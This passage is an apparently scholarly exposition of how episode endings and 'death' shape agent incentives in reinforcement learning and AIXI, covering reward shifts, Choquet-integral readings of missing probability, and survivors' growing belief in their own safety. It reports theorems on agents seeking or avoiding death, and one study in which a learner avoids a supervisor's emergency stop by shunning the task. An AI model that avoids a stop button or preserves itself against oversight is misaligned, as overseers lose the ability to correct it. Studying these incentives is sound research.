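Practical reinforcement learning, which uses ordinary probabilities, has had the same problem for decades. Many tasks have episodes that end at different times, for instance when a robot falls over or a program finishes a game. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the terminal state of such a task as one that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0, which makes it a death-state.

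An algorithm can set the value after death to zero with a single factor in a formula. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the future reward for each action in each state. It corrects each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on teaching vehicles to drive without resets after each crash, gives the formula for episodes that end in a collision. The formula multiplies the estimate for the next state by 1 minus a flag, which equals 1 if the vehicle has crashed. After a crash, only the last reward remains, as in the recursive value after the last percept.

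A constant added to every reward therefore changes what an agent learns whenever its actions affect the length of an episode. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell helps to explain this. It concerns reward shaping, in which a designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and adds β · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. In the discounted sum, the potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel out. Adding a constant c at each step is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − β) everywhere.

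If the interaction never ends, shaping cannot change which policy is best. If an episode ends after n steps, a term equal to βⁿ times the potential of the last state remains. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this term can alter the best policy unless every episode ends in an absorbing state with potential 0. For a constant shift c, the term depends only on n, so it rewards the agent for ending early or late, depending on the sign of c.

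The effect is especially troublesome in imitation learning, because nobody considers how episodes end when choosing the sign of the inferred rewards. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* analyses methods that train a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner often receives the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so ending an episode can never be better than continuing it.

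A task with three states shows the consequence. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and from there to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner could instead go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing:

- The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.301 (in base-10 logarithms).
- The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 0.477.
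- The step back never occurs in the expert's data, so it earns 0.

With β = 0.99, the learner earns 0.301 + 0.99 · 0.477, or about 0.77, on the expert's route. It earns about 1.06 on the detour because it collects the first step's reward twice, so it does best by putting off the goal.

A better discriminator wouldn't fix this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a perfect one, which gives a fixed positive reward R for the expert's action and 0 for anything else. In the three-state task, the expert's route earns R · (1 + β) and the detour earns R · (1 + β² + β³), so the detour earns more whenever β is above about 0.62.

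The same bias can make a poor algorithm look good. In one experiment in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, an untrained discriminator gave every step the probability 0.5, so the learner received the same positive reward whatever it did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the learner reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any expert data, just by learning to stay up.

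Other methods use the reward log D, which is never positive, so the learner instead does best to end the episode quickly, even by failing. With either sign, a designer must know in advance whether the task favours long or short episodes. Learning a reward for the end state removes this need. In experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward and the end state's reward fixed at 0, the learner failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, whereas the version with a learned end reward picked up the task quickly.

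In recent work, researchers often set the sign of the rewards by hand instead. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) train robot arms on tasks that end only when the robot succeeds. They note that positive rewards would encourage the agent to "stay alive" and never finish, so they subtract the largest reward from all of them and clip the results to keep them negative. Ending the task then becomes the best outcome, as in Theorem 8, which is what they want here. If dropping the object also ended the task, negative rewards would encourage the agent to drop it.

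*HuMBLE* (2026) trains robots to walk and treats ending an episode early as a failure. It adds the same positive reward at every step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

A designer can also put a penalty on the event that ends the episode. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study learners whose supervisor can only press an emergency stop that ends the run. The step that triggers the stop earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so by these rewards alone a run without a stop is worth 0 and a run with one is worth less. A learner can avoid the stop without doing the task. In a landing task, the supervisor intervened when the craft came down too fast near the ground, and a learner trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground altogether.

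Learning rewards from people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour can also leave the constant undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that adding a constant to a function learned this way doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons. When episodes vary in length, this arbitrary constant can decide whether finishing is desirable. One solution the paper gives is to follow every finished episode with endless steps with a reward of 0. It also suggests that poor results without such steps may partly explain why researchers commonly force all episodes to have the same length.

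For some objectives, death naturally has value 0. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulate an agent that moves between two food sources on a small grid and dies when its energy runs out. In one version, the agent has no external reward and maximises the variety of its future actions, measured by their entropy. A dead agent has only one action left, so its entropy is 0, while a living agent's entropy is never negative. Staying alive is therefore never worse than dying, as under Theorem 7, and a designer cannot shift these values without changing the objective.

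They compare this agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which an agent seeks informative states and states that match its built-in preferences. The designer of an active inference agent has to give death a low preference and choose a value for the terminal state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that this terminal value determines how much exploration the agent gives up for caution.

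## Reading the missing probability as ignorance instead of death

The results on seeking and avoiding death depend on assigning value 0 to every missing branch. This is easy to defend for a single environment that can really end, such as the perilous environment, which stops sending percepts half the time after action 2. But the missing probability in AIXI's mixture comes from the candidate programs, and nobody chose those for what they imply about dying.

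### Silent programs and real dangers

Whether a program halts or loops forever has no obvious connection with danger to an agent. In any ordinary programming language, for example, a program that prints a billion 1s and then stops is very short, while one that stops after 1,483,920,617 of them has to spell out the whole number. The mixture therefore gives an ending after a billion 1s a higher probability than an ending after most other ten-digit numbers of them, although a round number is no more hazardous than any other.

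Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the loss of probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. Wyeth repeats the doubt in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing an updated version of their paper. In 2015, Leike and Hutter spoke informally of the environment having ended when probability goes missing, but none of their proofs depends on this. They called the question of whether environments can really end "a philosophical debate we do not want to engage in".

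### What a defender can reply

Martin and colleagues describe the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, but that estimate can be poor. AIXI's initial beliefs about everything else are just as arbitrary. For example, it starts out expecting simple weather because short programs produce simple weather. Experience can correct that belief in either direction, but the agent can never observe that its percepts have stopped.

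A defender of the death interpretation can also reply that, by definition, a program that stops outputting percepts describes a world in which the agent is dead. This is a good reply if each program is a literal hypothesis about where the percepts come from. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that one can instead use the mixture as an effective way to pool predictions, without believing that any of the candidate programs is true. A program that stops outputting percepts has then only stopped making predictions, just as a forecaster who stops issuing forecasts is not predicting an end to the weather.

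Finally, a defender of the death reading can argue that the name doesn't matter, because by the equivalence theorem an agent that maximises the recursive value acts exactly as if silence were a death-state with reward 0. This argument is much weaker if a different reading predicts the same behaviour, and Wyeth and Hutter have one that does so for the usual range of rewards.

### A semimeasure as a set of distributions

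Their alternative comes from imprecise probability, a theory for decision-makers who have too little information to settle on one probability distribution. Such a decision-maker uses a credal set, which is a convex set of distributions (one that also contains every weighted average of its members). Vanessa Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, uses credal sets to handle cases where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that reinforcement learning theory has rarely studied such cases.

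For a semimeasure ν, Wyeth and Hutter use a credal set called the core. It contains every probability measure p with

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

Every member of the core gives each string at least as much probability as ν does. In the earlier example with the programs Steady, Switch and Mute, the second symbol was a 1 with probability 1/2 and a 0 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 was missing. The core contains every way of dividing that 1/4 between the two symbols, so the probability of a 1 can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. Normalisation gives 2/3, which is within this range. The normalised distribution always belongs to the core, because normalising never lowers the probability of any string.

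### The Choquet integral

A policy now has many expected returns, one for each distribution in the set. Wyeth and Hutter reduce them to a single number with an integral that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a return f, it is

∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db over all b > 0, minus ∫ [1 − ν(f ≥ b)] db over all b < 0.

If f is never negative, the second part is 0. The first part adds up, over all levels b, the probability that the return is at least b. For ordinary probabilities this gives the expected value.

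Suppose a gamble can pay only 3 or 1. It pays 3 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining probability of 1/4 is missing. The payment is always at least 1, so the levels from 0 to 1 have probability 1. The levels from 1 to 3 have probability 1/2, because only a payment of 3 reaches them, so the integral is 1 + 2 · 1/2 = 2. If the missing probability counted as a payment of 0, the gamble would be worth 3/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. After normalisation, it would be worth 1.75 / 0.75, or about 2.33.

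Giving the missing quarter to the smaller payment also yields 2. This follows from a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, cited by Wyeth and Hutter. It shows that, for bounded returns and semimeasures like these, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the core gives. An agent that maximises it therefore follows a max-min rule, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

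### Why it usually equals the standard value

Let P(x) be the probability that the history stops at x. The extended semimeasure counts P(x) towards an event only if every infinite continuation of x belongs to that event. The event "the return is at least b" contains every continuation of x exactly when the worst continuation returns at least b. The integral therefore assigns a history that stops at x the return of its worst continuation.

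If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst continuation of x gives reward 0 forever. Its return is then the discounted reward the agent has already collected in x, and the recursive value assigns the same return to a history that ends at x. The two values are therefore equal, as Wyeth and Hutter prove in their Theorem 11.

With rewards from 0 to 1, AIXI behaves the same whether the missing probability means death or ignorance. The self-preservation result in Theorem 7 doesn't depend on reading it as death, because an agent that expects the worst wherever probability is missing also avoids actions that leave all of it missing.

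### The perilous environment again

The two values differ when the lowest possible reward, m, is not 0. A history that stops is then topped up with m at every later step. With S again the discounted share of time alive and V the recursive value, the Choquet value is

V + (1 − S) · m.

This is the value in an environment with an explicit death-state whose death-reward is m.

In the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, so m is 1. Always taking action 1 carries no risk and is worth 1, as before. Always taking action 2 had V = 2/3 and S = 1/3, so it is now worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. The definition gives the same result. Levels up to 1 have probability 1, levels between 1 and 3/2 have probability 1/2, levels between 3/2 and 7/4 have probability 1/4, and so on, so the integral is

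1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 4/3.

Action 1 has the higher recursive value, 1 against 2/3, and action 2 has the higher Choquet value, 4/3 against 1. Wyeth and Hutter note only that always taking action 2 has a higher Choquet value than recursive value, but the reversed preference between the actions follows directly. The Choquet rule is pessimistic but makes the agent bolder, because the worst the agent can imagine is a reward of 1 for ever, which is all it would get by playing safe.

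The result depends heavily on which rewards count as possible. If the designer counts 0 as possible, even though the environment never gives it, m becomes 0 and action 1 is better again. The worst case also includes a reward of 1 after action 2, which never happens while the environment is running. If rewards still had to match actions after the predictions stop, always taking action 2 would be worth 2.

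### Shifting the rewards

Adding a constant to every reward can reverse an agent's choices under the death reading, but under the Choquet integral it cannot. With discounts that add up to 1, adding c > 0 to every reward turns the return f into f + c, and the event f + c ≥ b is the same as f ≥ b − c. The shift therefore moves the boundary between the two parts of the integral from 0 to −c. Each level between −c and 0 used to subtract 1 − ν(f ≥ b) and now adds ν(f ≥ b), which is a gain of exactly 1 per unit of b. The total gain is

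∮ (f + c) dν = ∮ f dν + c.

Whether c is positive or negative, every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies can't change. This is because the lowest reward shifts along with all the others, as a death-reward would if the designer adjusted it by c too.

Theorem 8 has no counterpart under this reading. When all rewards are negative, certain silence is worth m and no policy is worth less, so the agent never strictly prefers silence. Yet in the perilous environment the agent also keeps taking action 2 after any shift, always with an advantage of 1/3.

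The ignorance reading doesn't require an agent to expect the worst, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. Some caution is arguably justified, since an agent has less control when it can't predict what will happen and will probably do worse than when it can. That would justify assuming a mediocre outcome, but not the worst possible one.

### Utilities for histories that stop

Wyeth and Hutter also define agents without rewards. A utility function u gives a non-negative number to every history, finite or infinite, and the value of a policy is its ordinary expected utility, where a finite history x has the probability P(x). This takes endings literally, and the designer has to decide what each kind of ending is worth:

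- If a finite history is worth the discounted rewards it contains, the result is the recursive value.
- Adding r_d times the discounts still to come gives a death-state with death-reward r_d.
- If a finite history is worth as much as its worst continuation, the result is the Choquet integral.

Other choices of u match no Choquet integral. Suppose u is 1/2ⁿ for a history that ends at step n, right after a percept reporting that a task is finished, and 0 for every other history. An agent with this utility wants to finish its task and then cease to exist. Every infinite history is worth 0 to it, so the Choquet integral would also assign 0 to the ending it wants.

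An optimal policy may not exist unless the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that, for any infinite history, the utilities of all histories, finite or infinite, that share its first n steps approach its utility as n grows. Events in the distant future can therefore make only a small difference. Discounted rewards meet this condition because the total remaining discount goes to zero.

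In Wyeth and Hutter's example of what goes wrong, the agent gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. Pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns 0. With the usual discounts the problem disappears, and the best time to press is step 2, which is worth 1/8, compared with 1/12 at step 3.

A fixed bonus for dying causes the same trouble. Suppose each step alive brings a reward of 1, discounted as usual, and dying at any time earns an extra, undiscounted 1. Dying after n steps is then worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ, and living for ever is worth 1. The agent does better each time it postpones death, but does worst if it postpones death for ever. To avoid this, the bonus has to shrink with time, as r_d times the sum of the remaining discounts does.

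### What a computer can approximate

The Choquet integral has an advantage in computability because it doesn't use the probability that a history stops at x. A computer's estimate of a string's probability only ever rises, but the stopping probability is a difference between such probabilities, so its estimate can rise and fall.

If a program that seemed stuck at x prints another percept, some weight moves from "stopped at x" to one of the continuations. In the Choquet integral, no continuation is worth less than stopping at x, so this move can't lower the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a policy's Choquet value is approximable from below if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and approximable from below, and the probabilities of histories under that policy are also approximable from below. The same holds for the best value that any policy can reach. Adding a constant to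 the utility function changes all Choquet values by the same amount, so the result extends to bounded negative rewards.

Under the death reading, this property fails when rewards are negative. A history that stops at x includes only the losses up to x, and each further percept adds to them, so the estimate falls whenever a slow program eventually prints another percept.

The practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter had already shown that a computer can produce guesses that converge on a nearly optimal policy, meaning one whose value is always within a chosen distance ε of the best. Their proof uses the recursive value and non-negative rewards. With Hutter's older value, this is impossible for some choices of programming language. Leike attributes the difficulty to the older value including only infinite histories, like the mixture that excludes programs with finite output.

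Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that approximation from below adds nothing to Leike and Hutter's result. It does help to show that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges on the ideal. Approximation from below tends to fail after the first percept, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the history. However, a policy that was optimal at the start remains optimal, except after histories of probability 0.

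### Normalisation as a third reading

One can also treat the missing probability as a flaw in the predictor and correct it by normalisation. Every history then continues forever, so there is no semimeasure-death to seek or avoid.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that the normalised mixture predicts data from computable sources as well as the original.

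The repair can help on other data. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. It proves that the normalised mixture's probability for the correct even bit always tends to 1. The same holds for the predictions of any computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and is always right when it does. The proof turns every program that contradicts the rule into one that stops at its first mistake, and such programs carry a vanishing share of the weight.

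On some of these sequences, the original mixture's probability for the correct even bit does not tend to 1. That probability is the normalised one times 1 − L, where L is the loss. Since the normalised probability tends to 1, the loss does not tend to 0. The mixture therefore gives an ending a probability above some fixed positive number infinitely often, on a sequence that never ends. As an estimate of the chance of dying, this is very poor. A defender could answer that no candidate in the mixture generates such a sequence, so good estimates were never guaranteed there.

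Normalisation has its own weakness, because the gap can be closed in many ways. In the example with Steady, Switch and Mute, sharing the missing quarter equally would give a 1 the probability 5/8 instead of 2/3. Lattimore and colleagues call Solomonoff's method the most attractive philosophically and technically, but acknowledge that there are others. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical choice and suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification.

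Normalisation is dangerous if an environment really can end. In the normalised perilous environment, action 2 always gives a reward of 2, so taking it forever has value 2. An agent that believed this and kept taking action 2 in the original environment would receive one percept on average before the environment ended.

| | Death | Ignorance | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the missing probability | The interaction ends | Unknown percepts follow | A flaw to repair |
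| Worth of a history that stops | Rewards so far | Rewards so far, then the lowest reward for ever | No history stops |
| Always action 1 in the perilous environment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 in the perilous environment | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Worth of certain silence | 0 | The lowest reward | Undefined |
| Adding a constant to all rewards | Can change choices | Never changes choices | Never changes choices |
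| Value at the start approximable from below | If rewards are non-negative | For any bounded rewards | Not in general |

In the perilous environment, only the death reading gives the reward that an agent would actually collect, because the endings there are part of the design. AIXI's mixture also contains programs that stop producing percepts because they are stuck in a loop, and it combines the missing probability from both into a single number. A reading that suits one kind of silence will therefore misjudge the other. The problem doesn't arise when a candidate environment represents a danger with a death-percept instead of silence, because that danger involves no missing probability and all three readings give it the same value.

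## Why surviving convinces a Bayesian agent that it is safe

An agent that knows its environment also knows its chance of dying at each step. AIXI has to estimate that chance, and its estimate is the loss of its mixture, L_ξ(h, a). Every percept shifts weight between the candidate environments, so the estimate changes. Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how it changes. The proofs use only the weights and the missing probability, so the results hold however that probability is interpreted, but they are easiest to follow if it is interpreted as the chance of death.

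### The estimate in a safe environment

An environment is safe if it has no loss after any history. By Theorem 9, if the true environment μ is computable and safe, the agent's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step goes to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. The paper's proof uses a result from Hutter's 2005 book that the mixture's probabilities for the next percept converge to the true ones. There are finitely many percepts, so the sum of the mixture's probabilities converges to the true sum, which is 1.

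A direct calculation gives the same result and also limits how long the agent can go on expecting death. Let w be the prior weight of μ. The mixture is a sum that includes w · μ(h), so ξ(h) is at least w · μ(h), and

ln(μ(h) / ξ(h)) ≤ ln(1/w),

however long the history h becomes. The logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each step, ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that μ and ξ gave to the percept that arrived. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, each term is at least 1 − q/p. The average of 1 − q/p over the possible percepts, weighted by their true probabilities p, is at least 1 minus the sum of all the q, which is exactly the loss L_ξ. On average, then, each step adds at least L_ξ to a total that can never exceed ln(1/w):

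expected value of (L_ξ at step 1 + L_ξ at step 2 + …) ≤ ln(1/w).

If an infinite sum of non-negative terms has a finite expected value, then with probability 1 the sum is finite, so its terms go to 0. This proves the theorem.

For AIXI, ln(1/w) is about 0.69 · K(μ). If K(μ) is 100 bits, AIXI's estimates of its chance of dying at each step add up to at most about 69 on average over an endless life. It therefore puts that chance at 10% or higher on at most about 693 steps on average.

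### What a survived danger does to the weights

Suppose that the true environment μ is risky. Its normalised version, μ_norm, is a version of μ in which a percept always arrives, so the agent never dies. Martin and colleagues assume that μ_norm is also among the environments the agent considers. This is a weak assumption for AIXI, because anyone who can compute μ can usually compute μ_norm by division.

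By Theorem 10, the weight of μ relative to the weight of μ_norm never rises. The mixture's probability in Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio, so a percept e multiplies the ratio by μ's probability for e divided by the copy's. Because of the rescaling, this quotient is 1 − L_μ. Therefore

new ratio = old ratio · (1 − L_μ(h, a)).

The ratio stays the same if the step carried no risk and falls if it carried some.

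Suppose an agent gives equal initial weight to two candidate environments, which are identical except that one has no risk of death and the other has a 10% risk at every step. After the agent survives n steps, its odds on the risky environment are 0.9^n, which is also the chance of surviving that long if the risk is real.

| Steps survived | 0.9ⁿ | Belief in the risky candidate | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
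|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 47% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The estimates in the last column sum to about 0.68 over all steps, which is below the bound of ln 2, or about 0.69, for a safe environment with weight 1/2.

Each step the agent survives lowers the log odds on μ against μ_norm by −ln(1 − L_μ), which is called the hazard. The hazard is 0.105 for a 10% risk and 0.693 for a 50% risk, so surviving one coin toss counts for about as much as surviving six or seven steps at 10%. For small risks the hazard almost equals the risk, so a hundred steps at 0.1% count for about as much as one step at 10%. The total change in the odds depends only on the total hazard, not on what the agent saw along the way.

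If the total hazard is finite, survival never fully convinces the agent that it is safe. With risks of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.89. If the agent starts with even odds, its odds on the risky candidate therefore never fall below 0.89, which is a belief of 47%. This doubt does no harm, because almost no risk remains once the agent has survived the early steps.

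The prior could favour μ over μ_norm, but probably not by much. Adding a rescaling routine to a program that computes μ to any precision turns it into a program for μ_norm, and the routine's length doesn't depend on μ. If the original program is about as short as any other for μ, the prior odds in favour of μ are at most 2 to the power of the routine's length in bits. Each time the agent survives a 50% risk of death, this advantage shrinks by one bit, so a 100-bit advantage is gone after 100 such risks.

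The claim in the paper's abstract that the agent's "posterior belief that it will survive increases over time" is stronger than Theorem 10, which compares only two candidates. If the 10% risk in the example began at step 11, the agent's estimate of its chance of dying would be 0 for ten steps and then rise to 5%. Belief in the true, risky environment can also rise. Suppose μ always produces the same percept as long as the agent lives, with a 10% risk of death, and a third candidate produces that percept only half the time. If all three candidates start with a weight of 1/3, one survived step raises μ to 0.375 and the copy to 0.417, and lowers the third candidate to 0.208.

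### Damage and the deaths of others

People learn about deadly dangers from injuries, near misses and other people's deaths. A universal agent can also receive percepts that report such things, for example that its arm has burned or that nine out of ten identical machines never came out of a pit. No such percept is evidence for μ over its deathless copy, because the ratio is multiplied by 1 − L_μ whichever percept arrives. Normalisation raises the probabilities of all percepts in the same proportion, including reports of damage. In the copy, other machines therefore die in the pit as often as in μ, relative to everything else the agent might see, but the agent itself always comes out. The only event more probable under μ is that no percept arrives, and the agent cannot learn from that.

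Reports of damage can still make the agent more cautious, because they are evidence against candidates in which nothing dangerous happens. Suppose μ causes death with probability 10%, gives a damage report with probability 30% and gives an ordinary percept otherwise. Its copy gives a damage report with probability 1/3. A calm candidate gives a damage report with probability 3% and never causes death. The calm candidate has weight 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each.

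| Damage reports in a row | Calm | μ | Deathless copy | Estimated chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 27% | 34% | 38% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 3% | 43% | 53% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 42% | 58% | 4.2% |

The first two reports more than quadruple the estimate. The third lowers it because the calm candidate already has almost no weight, so from then on each report counts mainly as another survived step.

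A person who saw nine out of ten others die in the pit would expect to die there too, having no reason to think they would be an exception. AIXI can expect this only if its prior weights favor it, because no percept supports that expectation over a copy of the environment in which the agent survives.

### The limit in a risky environment

By Theorem 11, the agent's estimate goes to 0 along its actual history even if μ is risky, again for any sequence of actions. The theorem assumes that μ is computable and that μ_norm is on the list. Since μ_norm is itself a safe environment, the calculation for Theorem 9 applies to it, where w is now the weight of μ_norm. So the expected total of all the estimates under μ_norm is at most ln(1/w). The expected total under μ is no larger, because μ never gives a history more probability than μ_norm does. Martin and colleagues use the same argument, but with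 the squared differences between the predictions of ξ and μ_norm in place of the loss.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" extends Theorems 9 and 10 to AIξ in general, but states in a footnote that Theorem 11 relies on AIXI's universal prior. The calculation suggests otherwise, because it only requires μ_norm to have positive weight. The universal prior gives μ_norm positive weight whenever it is computable, and the bound becomes 0.69 · K(μ_norm). An AIξ with fewer candidate environments may not include μ_norm. If μ is the only candidate, the agent is AIμ, and in an environment with a constant 10% risk of death it always estimates 10%.

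According to the theorem, the estimate goes to 0 "with μ-probability 1", but this can be vacuous. If μ has a 10% risk of death at every step, the chance of being alive after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which goes to 0, so the set of all endless histories has μ-probability 0. The theorem then holds only in the sense that the endless histories on which the estimate does not go to 0 have probability 0, and in that sense one could also prove that the estimate goes to 1.

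The phrase does have content if μ gives the agent some chance of living forever. But the probability that μ gives to a history is the copy's probability times the product of the factors 1 − L_μ at each step. If the total hazard along an endless history is infinite, that product is 0, so all such histories together have μ-probability 0. Along the other endless histories the total hazard is finite, so the true risk also goes to 0. The estimate and the truth therefore agree in the long run in every case where the theorem gives information about μ. This does not support the paper's remark that the convergence occurs whatever the true probability of death.

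The remark holds if μ is replaced with μ_norm. Endless histories have probability 1 under μ_norm, and the estimate goes to 0 with μ_norm-probability 1, although the true risk in μ is still 10% at every step. If the risk doesn't depend on the percepts, the histories of agents that survive n steps in μ have the same distribution as n-step histories under μ_norm, so the average estimate among these survivors goes to 0 as n grows. One agent in 194 reaches step 50, and nearly all that do are convinced that they are safe.

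Theorem 11 concerns only the actions that the agent takes. What it believes about actions it has never tried may be quite different.

### Whether survival is evidence

Martin and colleagues find the result counterintuitive and attribute it to an "observation selection effect", a term they take from Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*. According to *Observer selection effects*, such an effect exists when some property of a thing is correlated with the observer existing. The usual example is a fishing net with six-inch holes. Every fish in the net is longer than six inches, but this is no evidence that the pond contains no smaller fish. Similarly, an agent that checks whether it is alive always finds that it is. If an observation that could not have been different provides no evidence, the agent should be no more confident that it is safe after 50 steps than after one.

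In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this idea to human extinction. The shadow consists of past catastrophes so severe that nobody would be here to find their traces. In their simplest model, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability 1/2, and humanity survives an eruption with probability 1/10. Given that we exist, the probability that there was an eruption is 0.05/0.55 = 1/11. The true probability, 1/2, is 5.5 times as high, so they conclude that we underestimate such risks if we rely on the historical record. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival goes to 0. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they recommend "no confidence" in estimates from history.

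Ćirković and colleagues use this against a 1983 argument by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe. Hut and Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon with far greater energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we could not have observed anything else. AIXI could not observe its own death either, so by the same reasoning its growing confidence that it is safe would be worthless.

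A story by the philosopher John Leslie supports the opposite conclusion. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He could not have observed being hit, but it would be absurd for him to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. Suppose that before the volley he thought there was one chance in a million of a plot to spare him, and that an honest marksman misses one shot in a hundred. Fifty honest misses have a probability of 10 to the minus 100, so he should now be practically certain of the plot. The universal agent reasons the same way when it moves its weight from μ to the copy.

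On the standard Bayesian view, an observation is evidence if rival hypotheses give it different probabilities, even if the observer couldn't have seen anything else. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes this point with a second fishing net. Suppose somebody who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it. The wide holes are then good evidence that there are no small fish, although the net couldn't have caught one. In the ordinary story, we learn nothing from the holes because their size has nothing to do with the fish. An agent's survival has a lot to do with how dangerous its environment is, so it is evidence about that danger.

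Thomas also explains where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. In his model there is a possible eruption before each generation, and one member of the latest generation, Jack, counts the eruptions in the geological record. Suppose there have been eleven generations and one eruption, and that people survive an eruption with probability 1/10. Jack compares an eruption probability of 1/2 per generation with one of 1/11:

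- Life survives all eleven generations with probability 0.0014 if eruptions have probability 1/2, and with probability 0.39 if they have probability 1/11. Survival favours the lower figure by a factor of 281.
- Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption has probability 0.39 under the higher figure and 0.10 under the lower one. This favours the higher figure by a factor of 3.9.

The combined evidence favours 1/11 by a factor of 72. Ignoring that the eruption could have been fatal gives the same number, because the chance of surviving it is 1/10 under both hypotheses and cancels. This leaves the chance of one eruption and ten quiet generations, as if each generation were a coin toss. The record seems to have too few eruptions for the true rate only if one leaves out the evidence from survival. Thomas compares this omission to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical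 test.

Thomas raises the same objection to a 2019 estimate of the natural extinction rate of humans by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species is about 200,000 years old. With an extinction rate of 7 in 100,000 per year the hazard survived is 14, and with a rate of 1 in 100 million it is 0.002, so our survival favours the lower rate by a factor of about a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this was misleading, because observers might need a long time to evolve, and their species would then always have a long past. So they also calculated the evidence assuming that humans had lasted long enough to become observers. If humans became observers only recently, survival then favours no rate over any other. Thomas answers that the assumption is itself a fact about how long humans have survived, and so belongs with the evidence. The forum post *Against Anthropic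 Shadow* also rejects correcting for the shadow, although its author describes the argument as extremely uncertain.

Thomas's most persuasive argument introduces a second observer, Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and learns everything that Jack knows about the Earth. She could have found the Earth lifeless, so no selection effect prevents her from inferring that fatal eruptions are rare. Once the two have shared what they know, Jack's only additional information is that he is Jack, which seems irrelevant to how often fatal eruptions happen.

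Thomas admits that one step is controversial. Some philosophers would set their initial beliefs as if they did not yet know which person they were. If catastrophes change how many people there will ever be, learning who one is can then shift one's beliefs about catastrophes, and the calculation could come out differently. Thomas prefers to start from beliefs that match the known chances in ordinary situations.

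AIXI avoids much of this dispute because it has its weights before the first percept, when it is already the agent that will act. At that point its survival is not guaranteed, since the loss is the probability that no percept will arrive. The argument that an agent learns nothing from surviving would be right if the weights already took survival into account. If someone assigned equal weights to "no risk" and "10% risk" after learning that an agent had survived ten steps, then lowering the risky weight to 26% because of those ten steps would count the same evidence twice.

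### Whether the agent makes a mistake

Suppose 2,000 agents start with equal weights on the two candidate environments, and half of them are in each. After 10 steps, all 1,000 safe agents are alive, along with about 349 of those at risk. The agents at risk now make up 26% of the survivors, and every survivor assigns the same 26% probability to being in the risky environment. After 50 steps, only about five of the 1,005 survivors are in the risky environment. Those five are badly wrong about their safety, and they have grown more confident with each risky step they survived. But no rule that uses only the percepts could tell them apart from the other survivors, since their histories are identical.

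The agent's belief drifts in one direction, which looks suspicious because a reasonable person cannot usually predict which way evidence will change their beliefs. A technician who watches one of these machines from outside, with the same initial beliefs, also sees the cases in which it dies. With probability 0.33 the machine dies within 10 steps and she becomes certain of the risk. With probability 0.67 it survives and her belief in the risk falls to 26%. Her average belief is still 50%. The agent has the same beliefs as the technician while it lives, but it never observes the cases in which she becomes certain.

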